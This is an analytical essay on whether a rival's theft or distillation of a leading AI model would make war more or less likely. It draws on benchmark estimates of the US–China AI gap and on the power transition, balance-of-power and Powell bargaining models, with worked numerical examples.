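# Parity, preponderance and war when AI capability leaks to a rival

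## What do parity, preponderance and a leaked AI model mean here?

Power transition theory and balance-of-power theory are theories of international relations that explain how the distribution of strength among states affects the risk of war. They disagree about what happens when a weaker great power draws level with a stronger one. Artificial intelligence adds a new case to this old disagreement. Suppose that the United States, whose companies build the most capable AI models, learns that China has a working copy of the best one. Both countries now have the model, so a lead that took years and a great deal of money to build has suddenly disappeared, by at least one measure. Does this make war between them more or less likely?

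Answering that requires distinguishing how strong the two states are from how good their AI models are, because the two are easy to confuse.

### Power and the distance between states

In this literature, power means roughly a state's ability to get its way against another state's resistance, by fighting as a last resort. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so scholars measure material things such as output, population and soldiers. Rauch (2018), in *Realism and Power Transition Theory*, uses gross domestic product and admits that it is a crude measure.

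Parity is rough equality of power between two states, and each study sets its own threshold for it. According to Rauch, the usual range is 20 per cent either way, so a state with 100 units of power is at parity with any state that has between 80 and 120. The result can depend on which state is the baseline. A state with 80 units falls within the range around 100, but the range around 80 runs only from 64 to 96, which excludes the stronger state. Rauch uses the dominant power as the baseline. Preponderance is a clear superiority of one state or coalition over its rivals. A power transition is the period in which a rising state, the challenger, catches up with the leading state and may overtake it. A dissatisfied state is one that wants to change the existing distribution of territory, rules or status.

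Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, predicts that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger has reached parity with the leader or passed it. Balance-of-power theory instead predicts that an equilibrium keeps the peace and that preponderance tempts the stronger side into aggression.

Some of the two camps' disagreement is only apparent, because they do not always mean the same thing by equality. Parity compares single states, while a balance compares whole alliances and can hold even when one member is far stronger than all the others. According to Rauch, both theories predict peace when alliances balance but no state is at parity with the strongest, and both predict trouble when states are at parity but one alliance outweighs the other. The theories contradict each other when parity and balance are both present or both absent.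 Rauch put the United States and China of 2015 closest to having neither parity nor balance, because American output was only slightly below that of China, Japan and Germany combined, and two of those three were American allies. Power transition theorists would find that reassuring, but realists, the school to which balance-of-power theory belongs, would worry about what Washington might do with its advantage.

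The speed at which a gap is closing matters as well as its size. In 2015 the American lead over China was wide, but by Rauch's count China had grown faster in every year from 1990 to 2013. Judged by size alone, the lead looks like preponderance, but the growth rates show a transition under way. Economic growth usually takes decades to close a gap that wide, so both governments can see it coming. A stolen model would close a gap in one capability in a day and leave the rates at which the two sides improve largely unchanged.

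### Stealing, distilling, publishing, catching up

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, did this with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers. A Chinese agency with a stolen American model could do the same, though it might lack a few things that are not in the weights. For example, CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

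Z.ai had published those weights on purpose. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret and give customers access only through an interface the company controls. Publishing the weights gives up that control permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy in private. The same is true of a stolen copy. But publication openly gives the model to everyone, including the publisher's rivals, while a theft gives it to one state, and the victim may not find out for months. That delay matters if one thinks wars start from what governments believe about each other's strength.

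*Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, an opinion piece from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes how distillation works. A developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model in bulk, collects the answers and trains its own "student" model to reproduce them, all without breaking into the systems that hold the teacher. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation. The student has its own weights rather than a copy of the teacher's, its developer still has to pay for training, and it can learn only what the answers reveal.

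How much capability is lost in distillation is uncertain, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) offers a hint. It tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code it likes on the target, while the most cyber-capable models did so on 20 of the 41, on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That is a guess, since fewer chips or different training priorities would produce the same result, but it fits how distillation works. A stolen copy of one of the stronger models would not have this weakness, because it would be the same model.

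The rival can also catch up in the ordinary way, with its own researchers building models on their own chips until these match the leader's. This is probably the slowest route, but it best prepares a country to build the next model. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says China has a large pool of skilled AI engineers and calls it a fallacy that the country can imitate but not innovate. A laboratory can do its own research, distil a foreign model and borrow from published ones all at once, so an outsider cannot tell from a good Chinese model alone how its makers built it.

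### How far behind are Chinese models?

The effect of a theft would depend on how far ahead the leader was. Estimates of that lead made in 2026 range from 3 per cent to nine months, largely because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (those with published weights) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score computed from many benchmarks. For each day up to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The test is lenient because an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score,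 the average lag rose to six months. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement.

Epoch compares open with closed models, not Chinese with American ones. As a stand-in it is not bad. The strongest open models in its table were Chinese, and keeping a model closed did not put a Chinese company further ahead: Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 151.6. Two other omissions worry me less than they should worry a government

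 that fears theft. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Epoch says that both may make the true gap larger than its estimate. The model that a thief would want most may be one that the public has never used.

AISI's figure of four to seven months covers hacking only. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models. It also left unresolved whether those models would match the jump in hacking ability that came with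 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

They seem to have come near it within about half a year. In July, Kimi K3 still fell well short, reaching step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete exploits on its own. Because they write for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, an outside estimate is useful. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which dates that estimate to 16 October 2026, also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

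CAISI compares the two countries directly. It found DeepSeek's V4, from April 2026, about eight months behind leading US models across hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GLM-5.2 came out level overall with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Such averages hide a great deal, as some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models show (all in per cent):

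| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in public code) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

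The models now score almost the same on the mathematics and science questions. Their scores differ more on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, so developers cannot easily train for it.

There is reason to distrust the smallest published estimate of the US lead over China in AI. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put top Chinese models 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate rests on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. A small difference in scores on one test can coexist with a lag of many months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed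 models by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open models may inflate the gap on the private ones. JPMorganChase thinks the gap is narrower than benchmarks suggest, but its scorecard is a qualitative judgement that counts cost and market share as part of the contest over models.

The private tests are better evidence, and a lag of six to eight months in overall ability is a fair estimate for 2026. The lag may be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, pointing to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, though this was a forecast rather than a measurement.

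None of these numbers measures parity in the political scientists' sense. China would fall well inside Rauch's 20 per cent corridor on LiveBench but far outside it on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third of what Mythos Preview did. Neither benchmark measures national power, and JPMorganChase counts models as only one of seven dimensions of the rivalry, alongside others such as hardware, energy and finance.

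It is more useful to measure a theft in months. If a rival is seven months behind and steals today's best model, it gets a model that its own laboratories would have matched in seven months. Unless the copy speeds up its research, the leader's next release reopens the gap, and after seven months the rival has nothing it would not have had anyway. The next release may come soon. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

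## Why might war be likeliest when a challenger nears parity?

A seven-month gain in one technology matters for war only if closeness in power is dangerous. In his 1958 textbook, *World Politics*, Organski argued that it is. On his account, a major war needs a state with both a decent chance of winning and a strong wish to change things, conditions that political scientists call opportunity and willingness. A weak state with a grievance usually puts up with it because it would lose a war, while a strong state without a grievance has nothing to fight the leader over. The two conditions tend to come together when a latecomer catches up with the leading state.

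### From hierarchy to war

In *Power Transition Theory*, Tammen, Kugler and Lemke start from a hierarchy in which states cooperate and compete to varying degrees, whereas realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. One dominant state sits at the top, with the great powers just below it and other states further down. The dominant state doesn't govern the others, but it and its supporters were there when the international order took shape, and they took most of the benefits.

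States grow at different rates. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1981) traces a country's power to its size and to how well it uses what it has, which mostly means how productive its economy is and how efficiently its government can draw on people and resources for national purposes. At the time, it placed India and Indonesia near the bottom of the development scale, China and Brazil part of the way up, and the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union at or near maturity. A very large country that develops late is a likely future challenger, because its hundreds of millions of people multiply every gain in output per head. Organski predicted China's rise as early as 1958, but *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (Kim and Gates, 2015) notes that he was much more cautious about predicting a great war between China and the United States.

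A challenger with half the leader's power can make demands, but the leader can refuse them because both sides know who would win a war. Once the challenger has grown to near parity, neither side knows, so its threats become believable and it might gamble on war. On this view, preponderance keeps the peace because the weaker side has no hope of winning.

The challenger's willingness to fight comes from its late arrival. It became powerful after others had written the rules and divided the benefits, and the leader and its friends rarely give a newcomer more than a small part of what they hold. The challenger thinks its strength entitles it to more. It also expects to keep growing, which makes second place harder to accept.

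A challenger that is content with the international order can draw level with the leader and pass it without a war. Peaceful transitions therefore refute the theory only if the challengers were dissatisfied. But researchers have to measure dissatisfaction without looking at whether a war followed. If they judge a challenger's dissatisfaction by whether it fought, no case can refute the theory.

An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2020) on a book by the political scientist Steve Chan summarises his objection to the common assumption that rising powers necessarily want to revise the order while established powers defend it. Power transition theory doesn't need that assumption, since it allows for satisfied challengers, but Organski's account of latecomers makes the dissatisfied challenger the normal case. His account is much less useful for explaining a leader that breaks its own rules to hold a competitor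 back.

### How long does the danger last?

With the usual threshold, the dangerous band runs from 80 to 120 per cent of the leader's power. If the challenger grows at a yearly rate c and the leader at a rate l, the number of years inside the band is

ln(1.2 / 0.8) ÷ ln((1 + c) / (1 + l)).

Some invented growth rates show what this means for a challenger that starts with half the leader's power:

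| Challenger's yearly growth | Leader's yearly growth | Years to go from 50 to 80 per cent | Years inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 48 | 42 |
| 5% | 2% | 16 | 14 |
| 8% | 2% | 8 | 7 |

These figures assume constant growth, but countries that are catching up often slow down as they get richer. If the challenger in the middle row slowed from 5 to 2.5 per cent when it entered the band, it would need about 83 years to cross it. If it slowed to 2 per cent, it would never leave. The claim that war is likeliest near parity can therefore apply to a period of one decade or most of a century.

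A fast crossing could be safer or more dangerous than a slow one. If every year inside the band carries the same 2 per cent risk of war (another invented number), the total risk is about 13 per cent for a seven-year crossing and 57 per cent for a 42-year crossing, so the faster one is safer. But Organski and Kugler blame the difference in growth rates between the two strongest states for destabilising the whole system, which suggests that speed is itself dangerous. Opportunity and willingness don't settle the question, because a fast rise could plausibly leave too little time for resentment to build or too little time for the leader to make room. The answer matters a lot for a theft, which is about the fastest shift imaginable.

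### What did Organski and Kugler test?

*World Politics* argued for power transition theory, and *The War Ledger* tried to test it against evidence by comparing it with two older theories, the balance of power and collective security. Under collective security, the idea behind the peace settlement after the First World War, all states would join forces against any aggressor.

| | Balance of power | Collective security | Power transition |
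|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the peace | Rough equality | Defenders far stronger than the aggressor | A leader far stronger than dissatisfied states |
| Likely aggressor | The stronger side | A state weaker than the coalition against it | The weaker, dissatisfied side |
| Main source of shifts in power | Alliances | Alliances | Growth at home |

Collective security and power transition theory both predict that war is more likely when the two sides are about equal. A finding that major wars break out between equals would therefore count against balance of power theory, but it wouldn't show which of the other two is right. Those two differ in the last row of the table. If the danger follows growth at home, and alliances make little difference, that supports Organski's power transition theory over collective security.

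Organski and Kugler studied only major wars. Kim (1992), who applies their criteria to an earlier period in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, explains that great powers have to fight on both sides and the war has to be as severe as the major wars before it. Organski and Kugler examined roughly the twenty years before each war because they believed that the distribution of power takes a long time to change enough to matter. They also split each war into pairs of opposing states, so a war of two states against three would give six pairs.

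These choices affect which wars count. By Kim's figures, the Seven Years' War killed 992,000 people in battle, fewer than the 1,251,000 killed in the War of the Spanish Succession half a century earlier. It still counts as more severe because it was shorter and killed more people per year (124,000 against about 104,000). The War of the Austrian Succession, at about 40,000 a year, doesn't qualify. Robert Gilpin's list leaves out the Seven Years' War, while Jack Levy's includes the War of the Austrian Succession.

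If each major war must match the earlier ones in severity, very few wars will qualify. Splitting those wars into pairs of countries makes the sample look larger without adding much information. For example, Britain's and France's decisions to fight Germany in 1914 were linked, but splitting the war this way counts them as two separate cases. Kim admits that his own sample, built in a similar way, has this problem, and he treats his significance tests only as a rough guide to the strength of the associations.

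Organski and Kugler concluded that power transition theory fitted the evidence better than its rivals. That conclusion rests on a handful of wars because of how they built the sample, and reclassifying one or two of them could change it. Their finding is reasonable support for the claim that catching up is dangerous, but much weaker support for anything as precise as a band that starts at 80 per cent.

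### Who attacks, and when?

According to Organski and Kugler, the weaker power is more likely to attack. If they are right, we should expect a challenger to attack before it overtakes the leader.

A challenger that is growing faster than the leader has a reason to wait rather than attack before parity. If it grows at 5 per cent a year while the leader grows at 2, a challenger with 85 per cent of the leader's power can fight now at a disadvantage or wait ten years and fight with about 114 per cent. But if it waits, it attacks as the stronger side, which is the balance-of-power prediction. Placing the war at the exact moment of equality does little to solve this problem, since a patient challenger would keep waiting then too.

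A challenger may fight near parity rather than wait because it expects its growth to stall, fears that the leader will strike first, or overrates its chances. These explanations are all believable, but none of them follows from hierarchy, uneven growth and dissatisfaction alone.

Members of the school tried to fill this gap. The contributors to *Parity and War*, edited by Kugler and Lemke, used game theory and related mathematics to formalise propositions that had been intuitive. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) then judged the whole body of work by a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Roughly, a research programme is healthy if its amendments predict new facts, and it degenerates if they only patch over awkward ones. Their overall verdict was favourable, but they saw signs of degeneration in the work on the timing of wars, who starts them, and the causal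 mechanisms behind them. A government needs to understand all three to know whether it is in danger this year.

Kim and Morrow's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) makes a more basic objection. States press for changes whenever they expect to gain by it. If both sides can see the challenger rising, the leader should give way gradually as the challenger's bargaining position improves, so few grievances build up that could cause a war at parity. A predictable rise to 70 per cent of the leader's capabilities should affect the challenger's demands in the same way as a rise to 100 or 130 per cent. If grievances did build up enough to make a war long and bloody, both sides would foresee it and back away.

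In their own model, war happens because the two sides view a changing risk differently. For typical values of the variables, a rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates more risk, likes the status quo less and expects smaller losses from war. Dissatisfaction is therefore still a cause of war, but parity no longer has a special role.

I find the argument about gradual concessions too neat

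 as a description of great powers, since a leader may refuse a small concession precisely because it would strengthen the challenger's hand for the next demand. But the point about costs is hard to dismiss, and it leads Kim and Morrow to an interesting claim about how great wars start. Nobody sets out to fight one. The Thirty Years' War began with a Bohemian revolt against Austria, the First World War with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's war on Poland. Outsiders then joined in and made these wars long and terrible. Power transitions, on this account, help to cause the small wars, some of which grow. If that is right, asking whether the challenger or the leader attacks first is partly the wrong question, because in none of those three cases did the challenger open the war by attacking the leader.

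### Counting allies

The original theory compares single states. Kim (1989) notes in *Power, Alliance, and Major Wars, 1816-1975* that power transition theorists gave alliances little or no influence on major wars, while balance-of-power theorists thought them critical. Kim's revision of the theory includes allies, so the danger comes when the challenger and its supporters together catch up with the dominant power.

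Once power transition theorists count allies too, the two theories make opposite predictions from the same quantity. When states join the weaker coalition, balance-of-power theorists expect the resulting equality to bring peace, while Kim expects it to precede war.

His test covers 1648 to 1815, before most of the industrial growth on which Organski had relied. He built a capability index from army size, population and sea power, and adjusted each great power's score for the support it could expect from others. The weaker side's share of the stronger side's adjusted power ranges from 0.15 to 1 in his data. Kim calculates the effect of that share, r, on the probability of war as

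p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.139r)).

Moving r from 0.15 to 1 raises p from 0.62 to 0.96, an increase of about 0.34.

The calculation behind those probabilities leaves out every other term in the statistical model, so the change in the odds means more than the levels. Very unequal great powers don't go to war with each other 62 per cent of the time, for instance. The odds of war rise about fourteenfold between that extreme and equality. If the probability of war between very unequal powers were 5 per cent, the same increase in the odds would take it to about 43 per cent at equality.

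The formula also has no band near parity where the odds of war jump. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.9, and so does going from 0.8 to 1. This follows from the type of curve Kim fitted, so it isn't evidence for or against a threshold. The formula does support the looser claim that war becomes likelier as the sides get closer to parity.

I wouldn't put much weight on Kim's fourteenfold figure. His list of great powers includes only states with at least a tenth of the world's ocean-going naval strength, partly because he lacked sea-power data for the others. That leaves out Austria and Prussia, a major omission for European history between 1648 and 1815. He also counts states as allies if they had similar patterns of alliances, whether or not they had a treaty with each other. Still, his data are much better than none for this period, and his result agrees with Organski and Kugler's.

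Allies may also explain part of the disagreement over timing. Kim and Morrow observe that declining powers tend to look for allies, which delays the real transition until some time after the rising state has passed the leader in domestic strength. A war that seems to come well after overtaking when only the two economies are compared may have come at or before overtaking once allies are counted. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a determined defender of the theory can usually find a way of dating the transition that fits.

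### A shift from outside

Everything so far assumes that a state's power changes slowly and, apart from alliances, through developments inside the state. Organski tied his theory to industrialisation for this reason. In Kim's summary, he thought that once all states had industrialised, "great and sudden shifts in national power" would become less likely, and the world would need a new theory. He used "sudden" loosely, since the changes that he and Kugler examined took about twenty years.

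The University of Hawaii, drawing on a later book by members of the school, describes population as the slowest-changing ingredient of power and political capacity, a government's ability to control its country's resources, as the most volatile. But a government that gets better at raising taxes and armies is still using its own country's resources, while a stolen AI model comes from another country and arrives all at once.

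On Organski's own measure, the effect of a theft could be tiny. In the earlier example, the challenger grows at 5 per cent a year and the leader at 2. If the challenger starts with 70 per cent of the leader's power, seven months of ordinary growth would bring it to 71.2 per cent. Even on the very generous assumption that a theft moved the challenger's whole national power seven months ahead, rather than just its AI, it would still need a little over four years of normal growth to reach the edge of the band.

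The school's work on recovery from war also suggests that one-off shocks fade. Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars made up their losses in less than two decades and ended up roughly where they would have been without the war. They called this the phoenix factor and took it to mean that growth at home matters most in the long run. If that growth can undo a catastrophic defeat, it should easily outweigh the effects of a stolen AI model that goes out of date within a year.

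The bargaining argument is less reassuring. In Kim and Morrow's model, the leading state makes concessions because it can see the shift in power coming. If it doesn't know about a theft, it has no reason to concede anything. The rival knows what it has stolen, so it may demand more than before and be surprised when the leading state refuses. The rival could reveal what it has, but the leading state would then start looking for the leak and preparing defences against the model. Secrecy therefore hinders the gradual adjustment that is supposed to keep power shifts peaceful. Relative to its size, a stolen gain may well be more dangerous than a gain from growth, even if it is much smaller.

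Secrecy also delays the leader's fear. Organski and Kugler recognise that a shift in power can't influence leaders who don't see it as a threat. An undiscovered theft might affect the thief's confidence for months without affecting the victim, who would then feel the whole shock on the day the theft was discovered. The theft by itself shows very little about the thief's willingness to fight, because even satisfied states spy on one another.

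The closest parallel to theft in the existing theory is probably an alliance, which can also add outside strength quickly. The match is imperfect because an ally brings armies, factories and people and can switch sides, while a copied model adds a single capability that the rival keeps.

But if advanced AI speeds up economic growth, as its developers hope, theft could restart a power transition that the leader's invention had stopped. Suppose the best model adds three percentage points to yearly growth. If only the leader has it, both countries grow at 5 per cent, and the challenger stays at 70 per cent of the leader's power. If the challenger steals it, the challenger grows at 8 per cent and the leader at 5 per cent. The challenger then reaches the band in just under five years, about as soon as it would have if nobody had invented the model. To keep the transition going, the challenger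 would have to match every later model as well, by stealing again or by learning to build its own.

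## Why might parity deter, and what decides between the two views?

Balance-of-power theorists expect the same catching up to make war less likely. A leader that is far ahead can threaten its rival at little risk, because the rival knows it would lose a war. Once the two are about equal, each would face a long and damaging war that it might well lose, so each has a good reason to leave the other alone.

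Both camps accept that a much stronger state can often get what it wants without fighting. Organski counted this in favour of preponderance, since unresisted demands don't lead to war. His opponents see this as a problem because a state that gets its way so easily will probably keep asking for more, until it asks for something the weaker side would rather fight over than give up.

Hans Morgenthau called the balance of power an "essential stabilizing factor" in international relations, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his 1948 book *Politics Among Nations*. Kenneth Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* explains that Morgenthau traced conflict partly to competition for scarce goods and partly to a human desire for power itself. If Morgenthau was right, a strong state's neighbours can't rely on its good intentions for long and need enough strength to stop it.

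Waltz argued that even states that want safety rather than power will arm, because no higher authority protects them, and that each one's weapons frighten the others. He thought a state could have too little power or too much, because weakness may invite an attack, while great strength may lead other states to arm and join forces against it. He also wrote that without nuclear weapons, a country can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably succeed. An attack on an equal has no better than an even chance of success, which is the core of the case that parity deters.

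### Two states or a whole system?

Evidence about alliances should not be used to support a claim about two states, though it often is. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, quotes two scholars who made the claim about two states explicitly. Quincy Wright expected great instability in a world of only two states unless they were nearly equal in power or separated by a distant or difficult frontier. John Mearsheimer thought equality among the great powers promoted peace, whether there were two or several.

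The claim about a whole system is that no state should be able to overpower all the others together. Suppose three states have 60, 20 and 20 units of power. The first can beat the other two combined. If they instead have 40, 30 and 30, the two weaker states can stop the strongest by joining forces, even though neither is at parity with it by Rauch's threshold. If five states have 20 each, 11 different combinations of the others would outweigh any one that tries to dominate. More states and a more even distribution create more ways to block an aggressor, but this reasoning doesn't apply when there are only two states.

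A blocking coalition also has to form in time. Waltz points out that when there are several great powers, it is often unclear who should respond to a threat, and an ambitious state can hope that its opponents won't unite. Germany's leaders hoped for this before both world wars. Coalitions did eventually defeat Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, and Waltz takes this as a sign that too much power provokes resistance. These cases are good evidence that states combine against a dominant power, but since each coalition had to win a war, they are rather poor evidence that combining keeps the peace.

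Waltz's account of 1914 is even harder to reconcile with the view that equality is safe. Two closely matched blocs faced each other, and the members within each bloc were also roughly equal, so none could risk losing a partner. When Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Waltz contrasts this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States opposed Britain and France, its two main allies, and put heavy financial pressure on one of them. It could do this because it was much stronger than they were.

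Nuclear weapons reassured Waltz about the Cold War, and so did the fact that there were only two great powers. Each always knew where the threat came from and responded quickly. He admitted that two such powers tend to overreact, but thought this less dangerous than the miscalculation that comes with several great powers. Two great powers needn't be equal, though. If a stolen AI model brought China closer to the United States in power, the number of great powers would stay the same, so Waltz's argument about that number would give no reason to expect more war or less. A theft bears instead on Wright's and Mearsheimer's claim, which is about equality between two states.

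### Can both sides expect to win?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that no tangible evidence had ever supported the case for equality. Jane Takes On History's *Why Do We Have Wars Part II* (2022) explains that he based *The Causes of War* (1973) on all the international wars since 1700. His main claim is that wars start when two nations disagree about their relative strength. War is then a very expensive way of measuring that strength. According to a 1973 summary of his view in Kirkus Reviews, peace comes when the two sides roughly agree on the result.

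Parity may deter war by making victory doubtful, but this works only if governments doubt that they will win. According to a Hoover Institution discussion of Blainey, he found that leaders are typically optimistic when they start a war, and he thought war highly likely if two nations disagree deeply on a vital issue and both expect to win easily. It is easier for both sides to expect victory when they are nearly equal. Suppose that each government overestimates its own chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the true odds are even, both put their chances at 60 per cent. If the true odds are 80 to 20, the weaker side puts its chances at 30 per cent and still expects to lose.

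However, a government can prefer war to a bad deal even if it doesn't expect to win. In both of those cases the two estimates add up to 120 per cent, so the sides' claims overlap by the same amount. At 80 to 20, the stronger side thinks it has a 90 per cent chance and demands accordingly, while the weaker side thinks its 30 per cent chance justifies refusing. So near-equality is especially dangerous only if governments misjudge it more badly than a lopsided contest. That's plausible, since it's hard to be very wrong when one side is far stronger, but then the danger comes from bad estimates rather than from equality.

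Blainey also had historical evidence. *The Causes of War* (wiser today, 2007) reproduces a passage in which he observes that the military power of rival European alliances was most uneven at the end of a decisive war, and that decisive wars tended to lead to longer periods of peace. If equality kept the peace, one would expect shorter periods of peace after such wars. But after a decisive war everyone also knows who is stronger, which is Blainey's own explanation for peace, and the winner can redraw borders and rewrite treaties to match. The long peace that follows might owe more to the new settlement than to the inequality.

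### Power and benefits

In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on how closely the existing settlement matches each side's strength. He starts from two opposing effects of a shift in power. A state that grows weaker is more likely to accept any particular demand, but its opponent can see this and will demand more. The preponderance school emphasises the weaker side's readiness to give in, and the balance-of-power school emphasises the stronger side's growing demands. Verbal argument alone doesn't settle which effect is larger, so Powell built a mathematical model of the bargaining.

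Two states bargain over a territory, which can stand for any benefits the international order distributes. The challenger holds a share q and the leader holds the rest, 1 − q. They take turns making offers, and each can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer, or attack. The winner of a war takes the whole territory. The challenger would win with probability p and would lose c from the fighting itself, measured on the same scale as the territory. On average, then, a war is worth p − c to the challenger. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from a war than it already has, which for the challenger means that p − c is greater than q. The two states can't both be dissatisfied, because war destroys value and there is only one territory to divide.

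In the model, war happens because each state is unsure of the other's cost of fighting or, more broadly, its resolve. If each knew the other's cost, they would never fight, because the satisfied state would offer the dissatisfied one just enough to make attacking no better than accepting. Under uncertainty, a more generous offer makes an attack less likely but concedes more than necessary if the other side would have settled for less. A satisfied state will therefore often accept some risk of war in order to concede less.

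The states can haggle endlessly, but this makes little difference because the dissatisfied state either accepts the first serious offer or attacks. It never refuses an offer just to make a counteroffer, because it would have to go on living with a situation it likes less than war. A state that refuses and doesn't attack shows that it was never willing to fight, and it gets nothing.

Powell then works out the risk for a case in which each side thinks that the other's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely. The probability of war is

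|p − q| − (p − q)²

as long as the gap between p and q is no more than a half, and 25 per cent beyond that. A gap of 0.1 gives a 9 per cent risk, and a gap of 0.2 gives 16 per cent. When p equals q the risk is zero, whatever the two numbers are. A challenger with a fifth of the benefits and a one-in-five chance of winning is as peaceful as a challenger with half of both.

In Powell's model, the balance-of-power school is right only if the two states already divide the benefits equally, in which case equal power is safest. The preponderance school does worse, because the risk of war is generally highest when one side is much stronger. Powell compares his result with Robert Gilpin's account of great wars, in which the winner imposes an order that reflects its strength at the time, and that order fits the balance of power less and less well as strength shifts. This would also explain why Blainey's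 decisive wars led to long periods of peace.

Powell's argument also explains Organski's wars, because when Organski's latecomer reaches parity, there is a large gap between what it has and what it could win in a war. Powell attributes the danger to that gap rather than to parity, so the danger can begin long before the challenger catches up. If the leader concedes nothing, the danger can also last long after the challenger has overtaken it.

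### A worked example

This example simplifies Powell's argument to a single offer and uses invented numbers. A challenger has 30 per cent of the benefits, so q = 0.3. The challenger knows its own war cost, c, but the leader knows only that c is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.2. Both sides know that war would cost the leader 0.1. The leader can offer the challenger a new share, x, and the challenger either takes it or fights.

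When p = 0.3, the challenger's chance of winning matches its share. Even if war costs the challenger nothing, it expects 0.3 from fighting, which it already has. The leader expects 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and already has 0.7, so neither side fights.

Now suppose a leak raises p to 0.5 while q stays at 0.3. A war is then worth 0.5 − c to the challenger, which is between 0.3 and 0.5, so practically every possible challenger would rather fight than keep its old share. The leader expects only 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so it would give up part of its 0.7 to avoid one, but it doesn't know how much it needs to give.

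The challenger rejects an offer of x and fights if 0.5 − c is greater than x, or in other words if c is less than 0.5 − x. Since c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the probability of war is

(0.5 − x) ÷ 0.2.

The leader gets 0.4 if there is a war and 1 − x if there isn't. Weighting each by its probability gives the leader's expected result:

0.4 × (0.5 − x) ÷ 0.2 + (1 − x) × [1 − (0.5 − x) ÷ 0.2] = −0.5 + 4.5x − 5x².

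This is highest at x = 0.45, where its slope, 4.5 − 10x, is zero. The probability of war is then 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 25 per cent.

| Leader's offer (x) | Probability of war | Leader's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.400 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.45 | 25% | 0.5125 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |

The leader could guarantee peace by offering 0.50. If it offers 0.45 instead, it gains 0.05 three times out of four, but the fourth time there is war and it loses 0.1. On average, the lower offer is only slightly better for the leader.

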